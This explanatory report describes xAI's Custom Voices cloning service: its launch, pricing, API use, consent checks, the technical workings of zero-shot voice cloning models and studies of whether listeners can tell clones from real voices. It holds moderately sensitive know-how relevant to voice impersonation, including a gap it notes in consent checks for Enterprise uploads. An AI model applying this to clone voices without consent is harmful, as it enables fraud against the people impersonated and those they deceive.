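# Custom Voices: xAI's voice cloning feature in the Grok API

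## What is voice cloning, and what was xAI selling before Custom Voices?

Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. Custom Voices is a commercial voice cloning service from xAI (now called SpaceXSI), the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started and that makes the chatbot Grok. xAI released it in early May 2026 for businesses and programmers who build products on the company's models. The customer records about a minute of natural speech and has a usable copy of the voice in under two minutes, according to the company's announcement, *Custom Voices*. The copy can read out text that the speaker never spoke.

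In the announcement, xAI also promises that nobody can use Custom Voices to clone someone else's voice, because the service checks the speaker's identity first. Before it creates a voice, the speaker has to read a passphrase aloud, and software compares that clip with the longer recording to see whether the same person made both. The promise matters because a good copy of a voice is at least as useful to a scammer as to its owner.

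### Some terms

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. In a typical example from xAI's *Voice Overview*, a guide for programmers, the customer sends a one-line welcome message and the name of a voice, and gets back an MP3 file of that voice speaking the line. Speech-to-text (STT) software turns spoken audio into written text. A bank might use it to transcribe a recorded phone call for its files.

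A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation in real time. For example, a customer might call a shop about a late parcel, and the agent would look up the order and answer. One way to build an agent is to have STT transcribe the caller, a language model write a reply and TTS read it aloud. xAI's partner LiveKit, which supplies software for voice applications, describes xAI's agent in *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* as a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. Such a model can respond to a caller's tone, which a plain transcript loses. It also saves time, and LiveKit puts the delay before a reply at under 700 milliseconds.

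Customers can use these services through the API or the console. The API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own programs call xAI's models. For example, a language-learning app could send each new word to the TTS API and play the audio that comes back. The console is the website where customers manage their account and record voices. To clone their own voice, a customer reads into a microphone there.

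The second part of xAI's check depends on speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a recording of speech, and it is meant to capture who is speaking rather than what they say. If a woman records two different sentences, their embeddings should be close together. If her brother records one of the same sentences, his embedding should be further from hers.

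### Picking a voice and copying one

Most customers of text-to-speech systems pick a voice from a list. xAI's guide describes five built-in voices, which the company supplies to all customers. Eve, the default, is energetic, and Ara is warmer. Rex is meant for business, Leo sounds commanding, and Sal, which xAI labels neutral rather than male or female, is meant to suit most uses. A programmer chooses a voice by including its name in the request.

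A custom voice is a cloned voice that xAI stores in a customer team's account, and other customers cannot use it. Programmers use it in almost the same way as built-in voices such as "eve" or "leo". xAI's documentation page, *Custom Voices*, explains that each custom voice has an eight-character identifier, which programmers enter in place of a built-in voice's name.

xAI chooses the built-in voices in advance and has to answer any question about whose voices they are. For a custom voice, the customer supplies a recording, so xAI has to determine for every new voice whether the person in the recording is the person at the microphone, and whether that person agreed.

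This was a smaller problem when cloning was slow. The older method needed hours of speech, usually read from a script in a studio, and engineers then trained a model for that one speaker. Google Cloud still lets customers train a voice model on their own studio-quality recordings, according to its *Custom Voice* documentation page, last updated in May 2026. Speakers who record for days in a studio generally know that their voice is being modeled. Politicians and audiobook narrators were less protected because many hours of clean recordings of them already existed, but for most people the amount of audio required was an obstacle.

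Cloning from a short clip removes that barrier. Developers first train one large model on speech from many people, and the model can then imitate a new speaker from a sample, without another training run. xAI accepts clips of up to 120 seconds and recommends at least 90. Many people who have never been in a studio have that much speech online, in a video or a recorded talk. The amount of audio required now does little to stop strangers from cloning someone's voice, so any protection has to come from the service's own checks.

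### The company and its names

The company behind Custom Voices has had three names in 2026, which makes its documents confusing to read.

Musk started xAI in 2023 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*), partly because he had come to dislike OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he had helped to found. xAI later bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI but did not disclose the terms.

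xAI kept its name for a few months after SpaceX bought it. In May, Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX and announced the combined business's name. On 6 July 2026, the company announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI and put up a new logo, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX, which had gone public in June, had not yet used the new brand in its official filings.

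The name SpaceXAI lasted three months. On 4 October, Musk posted that he would change it again, after President Donald Trump had pushed for people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). On 10 October he posted a screenshot showing the company's X account under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The legal name had changed by 27 October, the date of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in which the company identifies itself as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas.

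When Custom Voices came out, SpaceX already owned the company, but the company still called itself xAI. For simplicity, this report calls it xAI throughout.

The renaming also affects the evidence, because xAI has edited old pages. The Custom Voices announcement dates from May, but its text now uses the October company name. It also refers to a "Speech to Speech" API, which in May was called the Voice Agent API. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to xAI's documentation, records the new name on 23 July. The announcement's current wording, including its safety claims, is therefore not a reliable guide to what it said on the day of release.

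### xAI's speech products before May 2026

xAI had been selling speech technology to outside programmers for less than five months when it released Custom Voices. It began with the conversational product. On 17 December 2025, in xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the company opened to paying customers the technology that already ran Grok's voice mode in its phone apps and in Tesla cars. The price was a flat $0.05 per minute of audio. xAI said that it had trained all the parts itself, down to the component that detects when someone is speaking. It claimed an average wait of under a second before the agent starts to reply, and first place on Big Bench Audio, a test of how well voice agents reason about spoken problems, with the testing firm Artificial Analysis verifying the result. Customers could choose among several built-in voices, Ara, Eve and Leo among them.

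In the December post, xAI also promised separate text-to-speech and speech-to-text services within "the next few weeks". It announced them four months later, on 17 April 2026, in *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026).

The speech-to-text API transcribes recordings or live audio in more than 25 languages. It can label who said what, and it converts spoken numbers and dates to written form. xAI charges $0.10 per hour of audio for recordings and $0.20 for live transcription. To demonstrate the API's accuracy, xAI used a sample mortgage call with many Welsh and Irish names. Its system made no mistakes on the call, while an unnamed competitor transcribed "Anghared Llewelyn Bowen" as "Anherd Lualin Bowen".

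A vendor's chosen example proves little, but xAI also published word error rates, roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong, for itself and three competitors:

| System | Phone call entities (names, numbers and the like) | Video and podcasts | Meetings | Telephone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok STT | 5.0% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| ElevenLabs | 12.0% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
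| Deepgram | 13.5% | 3.0% | 16.3% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| AssemblyAI | 21.3% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 11.2% | 12.9% |

The overall figure is a plain average of the other four, which favours Grok slightly. Most of its lead over ElevenLabs, a company best known for voice cloning, comes from names and numbers in phone calls. The two tie on podcasts and are a tenth of a point apart on ordinary telephone speech. These are xAI's own measurements, but even a sceptical reader would place its transcription near that of the best commercial systems. This accuracy matters somewhat for Custom Voices, which uses xAI's STT software to check whether a speaker has read the passphrase correctly. Matching a short, known phrase is much easier than transcribing a noisy meeting, though. A low word error rate is also not evidence that the software can recognise who is speaking, which is a different task.

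The text-to-speech API reads text aloud in a chosen voice, and customers can put tags in the text to make the voice laugh, sigh, whisper or slow down. According to xAI, all of these controls also work with custom voices. xAI's page lists the API's price as $15 per million characters.

Six days after that post, on 23 April, xAI released a stronger model for voice agents. xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) presents it as suited to customer support, phone sales and bookings, where the agent must take down addresses and account numbers correctly from people who mumble, interrupt or correct themselves. The name refers to the model's background reasoning during a conversation, which xAI says adds no delay. xAI reported that the model ranked first on τ-voice Bench, a set of simulated service calls with noise, accents and interruptions, ahead of voice models from Google and OpenAI.

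The main evidence from actual use came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service and by then a sister business of xAI. The model answers Starlink's sales and support line. xAI says that one in five sales enquiries ends in a purchase during the call, and that the agent resolves 70% of support enquiries without a human. It can send out replacement hardware and grant credits by itself. These are the seller's own figures, and the conversion rate means little without the rate that human sales staff achieve on the same line. Still, by xAI's account the system was already talking to real customers and making decisions that cost money. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list a newer model, Grok Voice 3.0, as available from 14 October.

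The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* notes that Custom Voices built on both April releases. Text-to-speech reads written text aloud in the cloned voice. A voice agent can use that voice to answer questions on the phone, with a delay of about a second. A suspicious listener who questions the agent therefore gets a reply in the same voice, which a recorded message can't give.

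Custom Voices let users copy a real person's voice from about a minute of speech and use it anywhere these products accepted a built-in voice, at no extra charge. xAI released it with the two-stage check on the speaker and, as The Decoder reported, a console library of more than 80 ready-made voices across 28 languages.

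## What did xAI release, and how is a custom voice made and used?

xAI made Custom Voices available on 1 May 2026, the date in xAI's release notes. Published accounts put the launch anywhere from 30 April to 2 May, and a tutorial by Build Fast with AI gives the latest of those dates. The launch post is no help, because it begins with "Today" and carries no date. The release notes don't always match xAI's announcements either. xAI entered speech-to-text there under 15 April, two days before it announced the service, and text-to-speech under 16 March, a month before. So the announcement may have appeared a day to either side. But the product was ready by 1 May, since on that day xAI's documentation already explained how to make a voice, how many a customer could have and which errors to expect.

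### Making a voice in the console

Most customers can make a custom voice only in the console. The speaker first reads the passphrase (the example in xAI's launch post is "My voice is my key") and then records about a minute of natural speech. If the speaker passes the two-stage check, xAI processes the recording and the new voice appears in the console as a card. The customer can copy the voice's identifier, a string such as "nlbqfwie", from a menu on the card.

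xAI promises all this in under two minutes. It is not clear when the clock starts. In its documentation xAI advises customers to record for 90 to 120 seconds, which would use up nearly all of the two minutes before any processing began. The promise makes sense if it covers only the processing, or if the speaker stops after a minute.

The model copies how a person talks as well as the sound of the voice, so xAI tells customers to match the recording to its intended use. A company that wants a support agent should record realistic support exchanges, with greetings, holds and sign-offs. An audiobook narrator should read a few paragraphs of prose at the pace of the finished book. If the speaker sounds as if they are reading from a script, the cloned voice will always sound that way too.

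The model also copies sounds from the room, such as echo from hard walls or the hum of a fan. Without a pop filter (a screen in front of the microphone), each "p" and "b" becomes a thump. Phone earbuds are good enough for recording, but they add noise. A clip from a video shot on a windy street should therefore produce a worse voice than a minute recorded in a quiet bedroom.

Customers can later change a voice's name and labels, such as "warm" or "narration", but not its sound. To use a better recording, they have to delete the voice and make another. Programs that still use the old identifier will then get an error.

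### How much speech it needs

xAI has given several answers to this question. It opens the launch post with "a few seconds of audio" and further down asks for about a minute. On a product page, xAI's *Grok Voice*, the company advertised cloning from "under a minute" of speech. In the documentation xAI sets no minimum and a maximum of 120 seconds, warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail, and recommends 90 seconds or more.

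These figures can all be true. The system can produce some kind of voice from a few seconds of audio. xAI asks ordinary customers at the console for a minute, and recommends 90 seconds or more for the best result, because a longer clip contains more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The "few seconds" in the opening line is therefore close to the minimum the system accepts, and xAI's advice implies that a clip that short will produce a poorer voice. It is hard to judge how much poorer, because xAI gives no measurements of quality at different lengths.

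The API rejects clips longer than 120 seconds, so a narrator with 50 hours of finished audiobooks can use only two minutes of them.

### From an identifier to a conversation

Suppose the owner of an online shop has cloned her voice and copied its identifier, "nlbqfwie". She wants a recorded greeting for returning customers. Her program sends the text-to-speech API the sentence "Welcome back. How can I help today?", the identifier, the language code for English and her API key, a secret code that identifies her account. xAI sends back an audio file of the sentence in a copy of her voice, although she has never spoken it. The program saves the file as "welcome.mp3".

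For longer texts, her program can keep a connection open, sending the text and receiving the audio in pieces. Listeners can then start hearing the audio before xAI has finished producing it.

A live agent takes a little more work. Her program connects to what xAI now calls the Speech to Speech API and sends a message with the settings for the conversation. According to xAI's *Speech to Speech* guide, one setting is the voice, which accepts a custom identifier just as it accepts "eve". Another holds written instructions for the agent, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A third lets xAI's servers detect when the caller has finished talking. The program then sends the caller's speech to xAI and plays the replies.

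She can also give the agent tools, such as a function that looks up orders in her shop's database, or the ones xAI supplies for searching the web and posts on X. She can set the speech to between 0.7 and 1.5 times its normal speed. If the agent mispronounces her shop's name, she can supply a phonetic spelling, which changes the audio but not the transcript. For phone calls, she can choose the low-quality audio formats that telephone networks use.

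The owner wrote the greeting that the cloned voice spoke. In a live call, the model composes the replies, so callers hear her voice say sentences that no one has read beforehand. She controls them through the instructions, the tools and whatever testing she does.

### What xAI suggests using it for

In its launch post, xAI proposes several uses for custom voices. A business could give its support agent its own voice instead of a preset. Video and podcast creators could narrate new episodes without recording again, and authors could turn a script into an audiobook chapter by chapter. Game studios could voice their characters without booking a recording studio for every line. A company could deliver its chief executive's keynote in Spanish, French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

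The remaining use xAI describes is giving people who have lost the ability to speak a personal voice instead of a generic one. This is probably the most valuable of the six, but it fits badly with xAI's safety check, because a person who can no longer speak cannot read a passphrase aloud. xAI also rules out cloning from an existing recording, so old voicemails and family videos won't help. In the console, the feature can serve people who know they are losing their speech and record themselves while they still can.

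In several of the other cases, the speaker and the customer are different people. The chief executive or the actor hired by a game studio has to read the passphrase in person, and the voice is then in the company's or the studio's account.

The keynote example also depends on how well a clone speaks languages that the speaker doesn't. xAI says custom voices work in every language its text-to-speech supports. It advertises more than 20 languages for live agents. Its list has 20 entries but covers 16 distinct languages, because it includes three regional forms of Arabic and two each of Spanish and Portuguese. xAI says the model can also converse in other languages, with varying accuracy. It has given no figures on whether an English speaker's clone sounds natural in Japanese or still sounds like the speaker.

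### Who can use it, and how much

Custom Voices is available only in the United States, except Illinois, which has a strict law on voiceprints. xAI set that restriction at launch, and it was still in the documentation as of the page's last update on 15 October.

Each team (a group of people who share an xAI account) can have 30 custom voices. If a team tries to add another, the API returns an error until someone deletes a voice or xAI raises the limit. Thirty is plenty for a shop or a podcast but tight for a large game. An app that offered each user a clone of their own voice would need far more, so its developer would have to negotiate a higher limit with xAI.

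Other teams cannot see that a custom voice exists. It doesn't appear in the public list of built-in voices, and if another team tries its identifier, xAI responds as if the voice didn't exist. A leaked identifier is therefore useless without access to the team's account. These restrictions protect the voice from other customers, but they don't prevent the team that holds it from misusing the speaker's voice.

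Only customers with an Enterprise contract can create voices through the API. Others who try get an error that directs them to the console or xAI's sales staff. An Enterprise customer's program uploads an audio file and gets an identifier back. xAI recommends uncompressed WAV files because the model would copy flaws left by compression, but it accepts many other formats, including the video formats MP4 and MKV. The customer can add labels for the speaker's age, accent, gender and tone, but only the audio file is required. The request has no field for a passphrase clip or proof of consent.

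None of these limits changed between May and October. The documentation from 1 May already had the 30-voice and 120-second limits and the same division between Enterprise customers and everyone else.

### The ready-made voices

Instead of cloning a voice, customers who want a distinctive one can pick it from the Voice Library, a collection in the console that xAI launched alongside Custom Voices. They can listen to a sample before choosing, and they don't need to record a speaker or get consent.

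The current size of the collection is unclear. In June xAI still advertised more than 80 voices on its product page, while its developer documentation described only five. Tech Dev Notes recorded that on 6 July xAI rewrote that documentation to refer to a larger roster and moved the details into a single table. By 22 October xAI listed 28 built-in voices there, including the original five.

xAI suggests uses for each of the newer voices, which include Orion, Luna and Zagan. It describes Carina as "soft, empathetic, and soothing" and recommends it for wellness apps and support lines, while Helix is meant for commentary and podcasts. Rigel has an Australian accent and Naksh an Indian one. All 28 can speak every supported language.

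The advertised figure of 80 voices and the documented figure of 28 probably cover different sets of voices, since for two months xAI advertised 80 while its documentation listed five. xAI has also edited the launch post, which no longer mentions the Voice Library. It may have withdrawn the other voices or just stopped advertising them there.

### Prices

xAI charges nothing to create a custom voice. Using one costs the same as using a built-in voice, but those rates have gone up:

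| Service | Earlier price | Price in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a custom voice | Free | Free |
| Text-to-speech, per million characters | $4.20 (April 2026) | $15.00 |
| Live voice agent, per minute | $0.05 (December 2025 to June 2026) | $0.08 |

xAI announced a text-to-speech price of $4.20 in its post of 17 April, and a copy on the website Devicebase still shows that figure. By June, xAI had raised the price in the post to $15.00 without changing the post's date, so it is uncertain which rate applied on 1 May.

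Generating speech is cheap even at the higher rate. The shop owner's 35-character greeting costs about a twentieth of a cent. Reading a 500,000-character novel aloud costs $7.50, up from $2.10 at the April price. Cost is therefore hardly a barrier for someone who already has a cloned voice and wants to generate long recordings, whether for an audiobook or for fraud.

Live calls cost more, at 80 cents for a ten-minute conversation, up from 50 cents. The increase probably came with Grok Voice 2.0, a model for live agents that xAI released on 29 July, because the price was still five cents a minute in June and the model after it cost the same as 2.0.

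### Grok Voice 3.0

That next model, Grok Voice 3.0, came out on 14 October. Customers can choose a particular version or the latest one, and xAI automatically moved those on the latest version to 3.0, as it had done with 2.0 in August. If a shop's agent uses a custom voice with the latest version, its clone may therefore have been running on a different model since October, without any new recording.

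In xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), the company published these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | OpenAI GPT-Live-1 | Google Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Speech Index (overall) | 86.9 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Big Bench Audio (spoken reasoning problems) | 98.5% | 97.2% | 90.1% | 97.7% |
| Human preference (Elo rating) | 1070 | 1011 | 1048 | 990 |
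| Task success | 94.8% | 94.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Full Duplex Bench (pauses and interruptions) | 97.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The preference scores come from calls in which people compare two agents without knowing which is which. An Elo rating, the system used in chess, turns the results into a ranking. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means that people would prefer Grok to OpenAI's model in about 53 calls out of 100, which is close to a tie. Grok's lead in task success is larger, but it barely improved on its predecessor in that measure, and most of the gain from 2.0 to 3.0 came from outside task success.

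*Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model beat Grok by 74.5% to 71.6% on τ-Voice, the set of simulated support calls on which xAI had claimed first place in April. xAI says its model began to answer about 40% sooner. Grok was also cheaper on Big Bench Audio, at about 2.5 cents a task against 3 cents for OpenAI's model. On EVA-Bench, an open-source test from the software company ServiceNow with more than 200 business scenarios, Grok led on accuracy with 74%.

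Riley also reports that Starlink's agent now takes about 20,000 calls a day. It resolves roughly 70% of them without a human, the same share xAI gave for support enquiries in April. One in four sales calls now ends in a purchase, up from one in five. These are again xAI's own figures.

On this evidence, Grok Voice is among the best conversational models on sale. But the scores measure how well an agent reasons, takes turns and completes a task, not how closely a voice resembles a particular person. To test cloning, someone would have to ask listeners whether they can tell a real speaker from the copy, or have software score the similarity. xAI gives no such results for Custom Voices in its launch post or its documentation. It offers only one pair of clips in the post, an original and a clone of a SpaceX broadcast host named Tyler, which readers can compare. xAI chose the speaker and the clips,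 and a professional host is likely to record more cleanly than most customers will.

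## How does a model copy a voice from a minute of speech, and can listeners tell?

xAI has not published the design of its cloning model. Neither its launch post nor its documentation explains how the model gets from a clip to a voice. The nearest thing to a clue is in xAI's December 2025 post on voice agents, where the company says that it trained its own tokenizer. In speech research that word usually means software that turns sound into a sequence of numbered codes. It can also mean software that splits up text, so the clue is a weak one. Other developers have published much more, and anyone who wants to understand xAI's model has to reason from theirs.

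### From a recording to new speech

ZONOS3-Mini is a small cloning model that the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, along with its training code. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Raw audio is too bulky for a model to predict directly. At the sampling rate Zyphra uses, a second of sound is 44,100 measurements, and a minute is more than 2.6 million. Zyphra's codec (software that compresses audio and rebuilds it) divides each second into 15 frames and describes each frame with ten codes, so a minute of speech shrinks to 9,000 codes. Each code is a 12-bit reference to one of 4,096 entries in a table, so the codec uses 1,800 bits per second, roughly a 400th of what uncompressed audio takes. One code in each frame mostly captures what the person is saying. The other nine describe how the speech sounds, each correcting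 some of the error left by the ones before it.

To clone a voice, the program places the codes of the reference recording before the new text, and the model continues from there. The model doesn't need retraining because the recording is part of its input, like an example pasted into a chatbot prompt.

This works because of how Zyphra trained the model, on 6.1 million hours of speech. In a typical training example, Zyphra gave the model a clip of one to 60 seconds and the text of something else the same person said in the same recording. The model had to predict the codes for that other passage. It could predict them better by copying the voice in the clip, so it learned to do that. After training on enough speakers, it can also copy the voice of a person who was never in the training data.

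Take the shop owner's greeting, "Welcome back. How can I help today?" It lasts about two seconds, so the model has to produce around 30 frames. For each one it calculates how likely the possible codes are, draws from the likely ones and adds the result to the sequence. If x is the text, r the reference recording and a₁ to a_T the frames, the probability of the whole greeting is:

p(a₁, …, a_T | x, r) = p(a₁ | x, r) × p(a₂ | a₁, x, r) × … × p(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1}, x, r)

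Each frame therefore depends on the text, the recording and all the speech so far. The model picks each frame partly at random, so the greeting comes out slightly differently each time.

Developers can also turn up the influence of the reference. The program runs the model twice, with and without the speaker's voice as input, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

score = score without + S × (score with − score without)

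At S = 1 the reference has its normal effect. Zyphra sets S to 1.5 by default when the model works from a speaker embedding instead of a recording.

Finally, the codec's decoder turns the codes back into a waveform. It can start while the model is still generating, and on a data-centre chip the first sound arrives 85 milliseconds after the request. ZONOS3-Mini also runs in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, so cloning a voice from a short sample no longer depends on a company's servers or any checks the company runs there.

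### Two families of model

ZONOS3-Mini predicts audio codes one after another. Microsoft's VALL-E made this approach famous in 2023, when it cloned voices from three seconds of speech by predicting audio codes the way a language model predicts words. Models of this kind can start speaking before they have generated the whole sentence, which suits live conversation. But a badly chosen code becomes part of the input for every code after it, and the speech may stop early or never finish. Zyphra used one stage of training to address these failures. It generated eleven versions of each sentence, paired every failure with the complete version that sounded most like the speaker, and trained the model to prefer the complete one.

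Diffusion models do not have to go through the sentence from beginning to end. They can start with random noise as long as the whole passage and turn it into speech in a series of small steps. Flow matching is a closely related method with fairly simple mathematics. If z is noise and y is a set of sound features from a real recording, training mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)z + ty, with t between 0 and 1

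The model receives the mixture and learns to predict y − z, the direction from the noise to the speech. To make new speech, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction until t = 1, using the text and the reference recording to guide every step. Such a model is less likely to get stuck in a loop, but the program must set the passage's length in advance. NaturalSpeech 2, an early diffusion system, trained on 44,000 hours of audio and could generate singing as well as speech, according to *When voices can be cloned*, a paper on singers and AI.

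Many diffusion models work with continuous numbers instead of picking entries from a fixed table. Using a table loses some likeness. When Zyphra compressed and rebuilt real recordings, without any cloning, the results scored 88.7 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. A competing codec scored 95.5 but used more than twice as much data per second. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) attributes that model's close copies to continuous features.

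The two families are also merging. FireRedTTS3 pairs a language model with a diffusion model, and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) presents a model that generates speech in order but without discrete codes. xAI streams audio in pieces, which both models that generate speech in order and diffusion systems can do, so the streaming doesn't show which kind xAI built.

### Why the room ends up in the voice

xAI warns that a clone can pick up delivery, echo and background noise, and Zyphra's method shows why. The codes describe all the sound in the clip, without marking which parts are the voice and which are, for example, a fan. Clark and colleagues write that raw reference clips carry prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and recording conditions as well as the speaker's identity.

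The training probably makes this stronger. Zyphra took each clip and the passage to predict from the same recording, so they would normally share a microphone and a room. If the clip had an echo, the passage usually did too. Their delivery would usually match as well, since someone who reads flatly in one part of a recording tends to read flatly in the next.

ZONOS3-Mini can also clone from a speaker embedding of 192 numbers, which holds far fewer such details. On clean read speech, clones made from the embedding scored 83.4 for similarity, and clones made from the raw recording scored 76.5. On everyday recordings, the scores were 77.3 and 58.1, so poor audio did far more harm when the model worked from the recording itself. xAI's warnings about fans, earbuds and hard walls suggest that its model also uses the recording or something nearly as detailed.

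A developer can clean up the sound, but the copy may then resemble the recording less. HeyGen, a company that makes AI videos of people talking, built a version of its cloning model with studio-style delivery. In *HeyGen Voice* (2026), listeners choosing a narrator preferred this version to ElevenLabs v4 in 61.5% of decided votes and to Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 in 77.9%. When listeners judged which voice sounded more like the reference, it won only 43.1% against ElevenLabs and 22.7% against Cartesia. A podcaster might accept that trade-off. Some room noise could help an impostor, though, if it makes the voice sound like a real phone call.

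Ten seconds of speech might not contain a question or a laugh, so the model has to infer how the person would sound. But xAI's advice that longer is better does not hold for every system. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish cloning service that at first gave the model the reference clip and its transcript, and had it continue the recording. With clips of 20 seconds or more, the service skipped about half of every text. The developers stopped using the transcript, used the clip only to set the voice, and added checks on each chunk of output. These changes fixed the problem, and the clones sounded as much like the speakers as before.

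Continuing from a transcript has advantages in other systems. When Clark and colleagues tested the model VoxCPM2, its similarity score was 83.1 with a transcript and 77.1 without. xAI doesn't ask customers for a transcript, though it could easily make one with its own speech-to-text software.

Alania-2's developers also offer a "professional" clone, for which they train a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of a person's speech. A minute is therefore enough for some retraining. xAI seems more likely to clone voices without retraining because, according to its documentation, customers can use a voice immediately after uploading a sample. However, xAI calls its product a "voice model", which could suggest retraining.

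### How developers score a copy

Developers usually publish two automatic scores. For word error rate, speech-to-text software transcribes the cloned voice, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the voice was supposed to read:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the text

For Chinese and some other languages, developers count characters instead. A low rate means the voice is clear and doesn't skip anything. It doesn't show that the voice resembles the original speaker's, since a clear voice that sounds like somebody else would score just as well.

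Speaker similarity measures likeness. Software computes one speaker embedding from the clone and another from a real recording, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Identical embeddings score 1, which developers often write as 100. The result depends on the embedding software, so scores from different tests aren't comparable.

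Clark and colleagues compared ZONOS3-Mini with commercial systems in English, German, Spanish and Chinese:

| System | Word error rate, clean speech | Similarity, clean speech | Word error rate, everyday recordings | Similarity, everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 2.49% | 85.0 | 3.30% | 76.4 |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 2.07% | 82.9 | 2.97% | Not given |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 2.42% | 71.5 | 3.89% | 61.4 |
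| ZONOS3-Mini (from an embedding) | 2.55% | 83.1 | 5.00% | 77.5 |

On clean speech, the error rates are within half a percentage point of each other. Likeness varies more, and a free model that runs on a phone is close to the best of the paid services.

The choice between model families seems to matter less than one might expect. Many developers use a test called Seed-TTS-eval, whose English part has 1,088 items according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026). On that part, *FireRedTTS3* reports similarity scores of 67.0 for F5-TTS, a flow-matching model, 72.0 for CosyVoice 3, which predicts discrete codes first, and 77.2 for its own model, which uses continuous features. Continuous features may help, but they evidently don't guarantee a closer copy.

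Oddly, clones got higher similarity scores in Zyphra's test than real recordings did. Across all the languages, two real recordings of the same person scored 73.8 on average, while ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2 and those from the best models scored 83.1.

The likely reason is that people sound different from one day to the next, while a clone copies a single clip. Zyphra's other tests support this. Clones from an earlier version of the model scored 58.0 against the clip they came from but 52.2 against another recording of the same person. Zyphra also tuned ZONOS3-Mini with the same scoring software it used for the final test, which could have inflated its score. But the tuning raised similarity by only 1.4 points, so it can't explain much of the gap.

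Outside developers have also measured Grok's text-to-speech, but not its cloning. *GEPARD* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.5% on the English Seed-TTS-eval prompts, in line with other commercial systems. Software that predicts how listeners would rate the sound gave Grok 5.10, the highest score of the twelve systems. Such ratings normally run from one to five, so 5.10 is above the usual scale, where small differences mean little. These results suggest that xAI's voices are clear and pleasant.

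### What listeners hear

Most tests of how closely cloned voices match the originals to listeners have used clones from xAI's competitors. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant cloning, using only two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips always had different words, and the researchers didn't mention that some of the voices were synthetic.

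The median listener answered "same" 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, but only 27% did so for every pair with a clone.

A larger study found clones less convincing. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, cloned with Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person 59% of the time, compared with 83% in the smaller study. They accepted two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, so the clones scored ten points below real speech. The recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people may sound quite different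 from one to the next. For real recordings of two different people, the figure was 26%.

Results for individual pairs varied a lot around the average. For about a quarter of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they heard two different people. Each of those pairs had only about ten judgments, so some of these results could be chance, but xAI's feature will probably copy some voices better than others.

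Tang and Groh also compared listeners with eleven speech models, most of them designed to recognise speakers or to learn general features of speech. The best model accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments. When a synthetic voice got a high similarity score, listeners answered "same" less often than they would have for real recordings with that score. Published similarity scores therefore probably overstate how much clones sound like the original speaker to listeners.

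In a separate test of whether people can recognise a synthetic voice, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half of them real, to another 300 listeners and asked whether each was AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave ElevenLabs about four minutes of speech per person, and their clones did even better. In one experiment, 50 listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The extra audio may have helped, but the researchers had also used only single sentences that people had read aloud, and had removed breaths and background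 noise from every clip, real or not. Both choices left fewer cues that the real speakers were human. Listeners labelled as human only about 40% of the voices that ElevenLabs' software had invented from scratch. Clones may be more believable because they keep some of a real person's quirks.

The lowest accuracy comes from the weakest study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 participants heard 16 short scam calls and correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5% of the time. The AI voices were stock voices rather than clones, and just two men recorded all the human calls. If either man sounded stiff, that alone could have pushed accuracy below 50%. Still, most listeners took six of the eight AI calls for human, often with some confidence.

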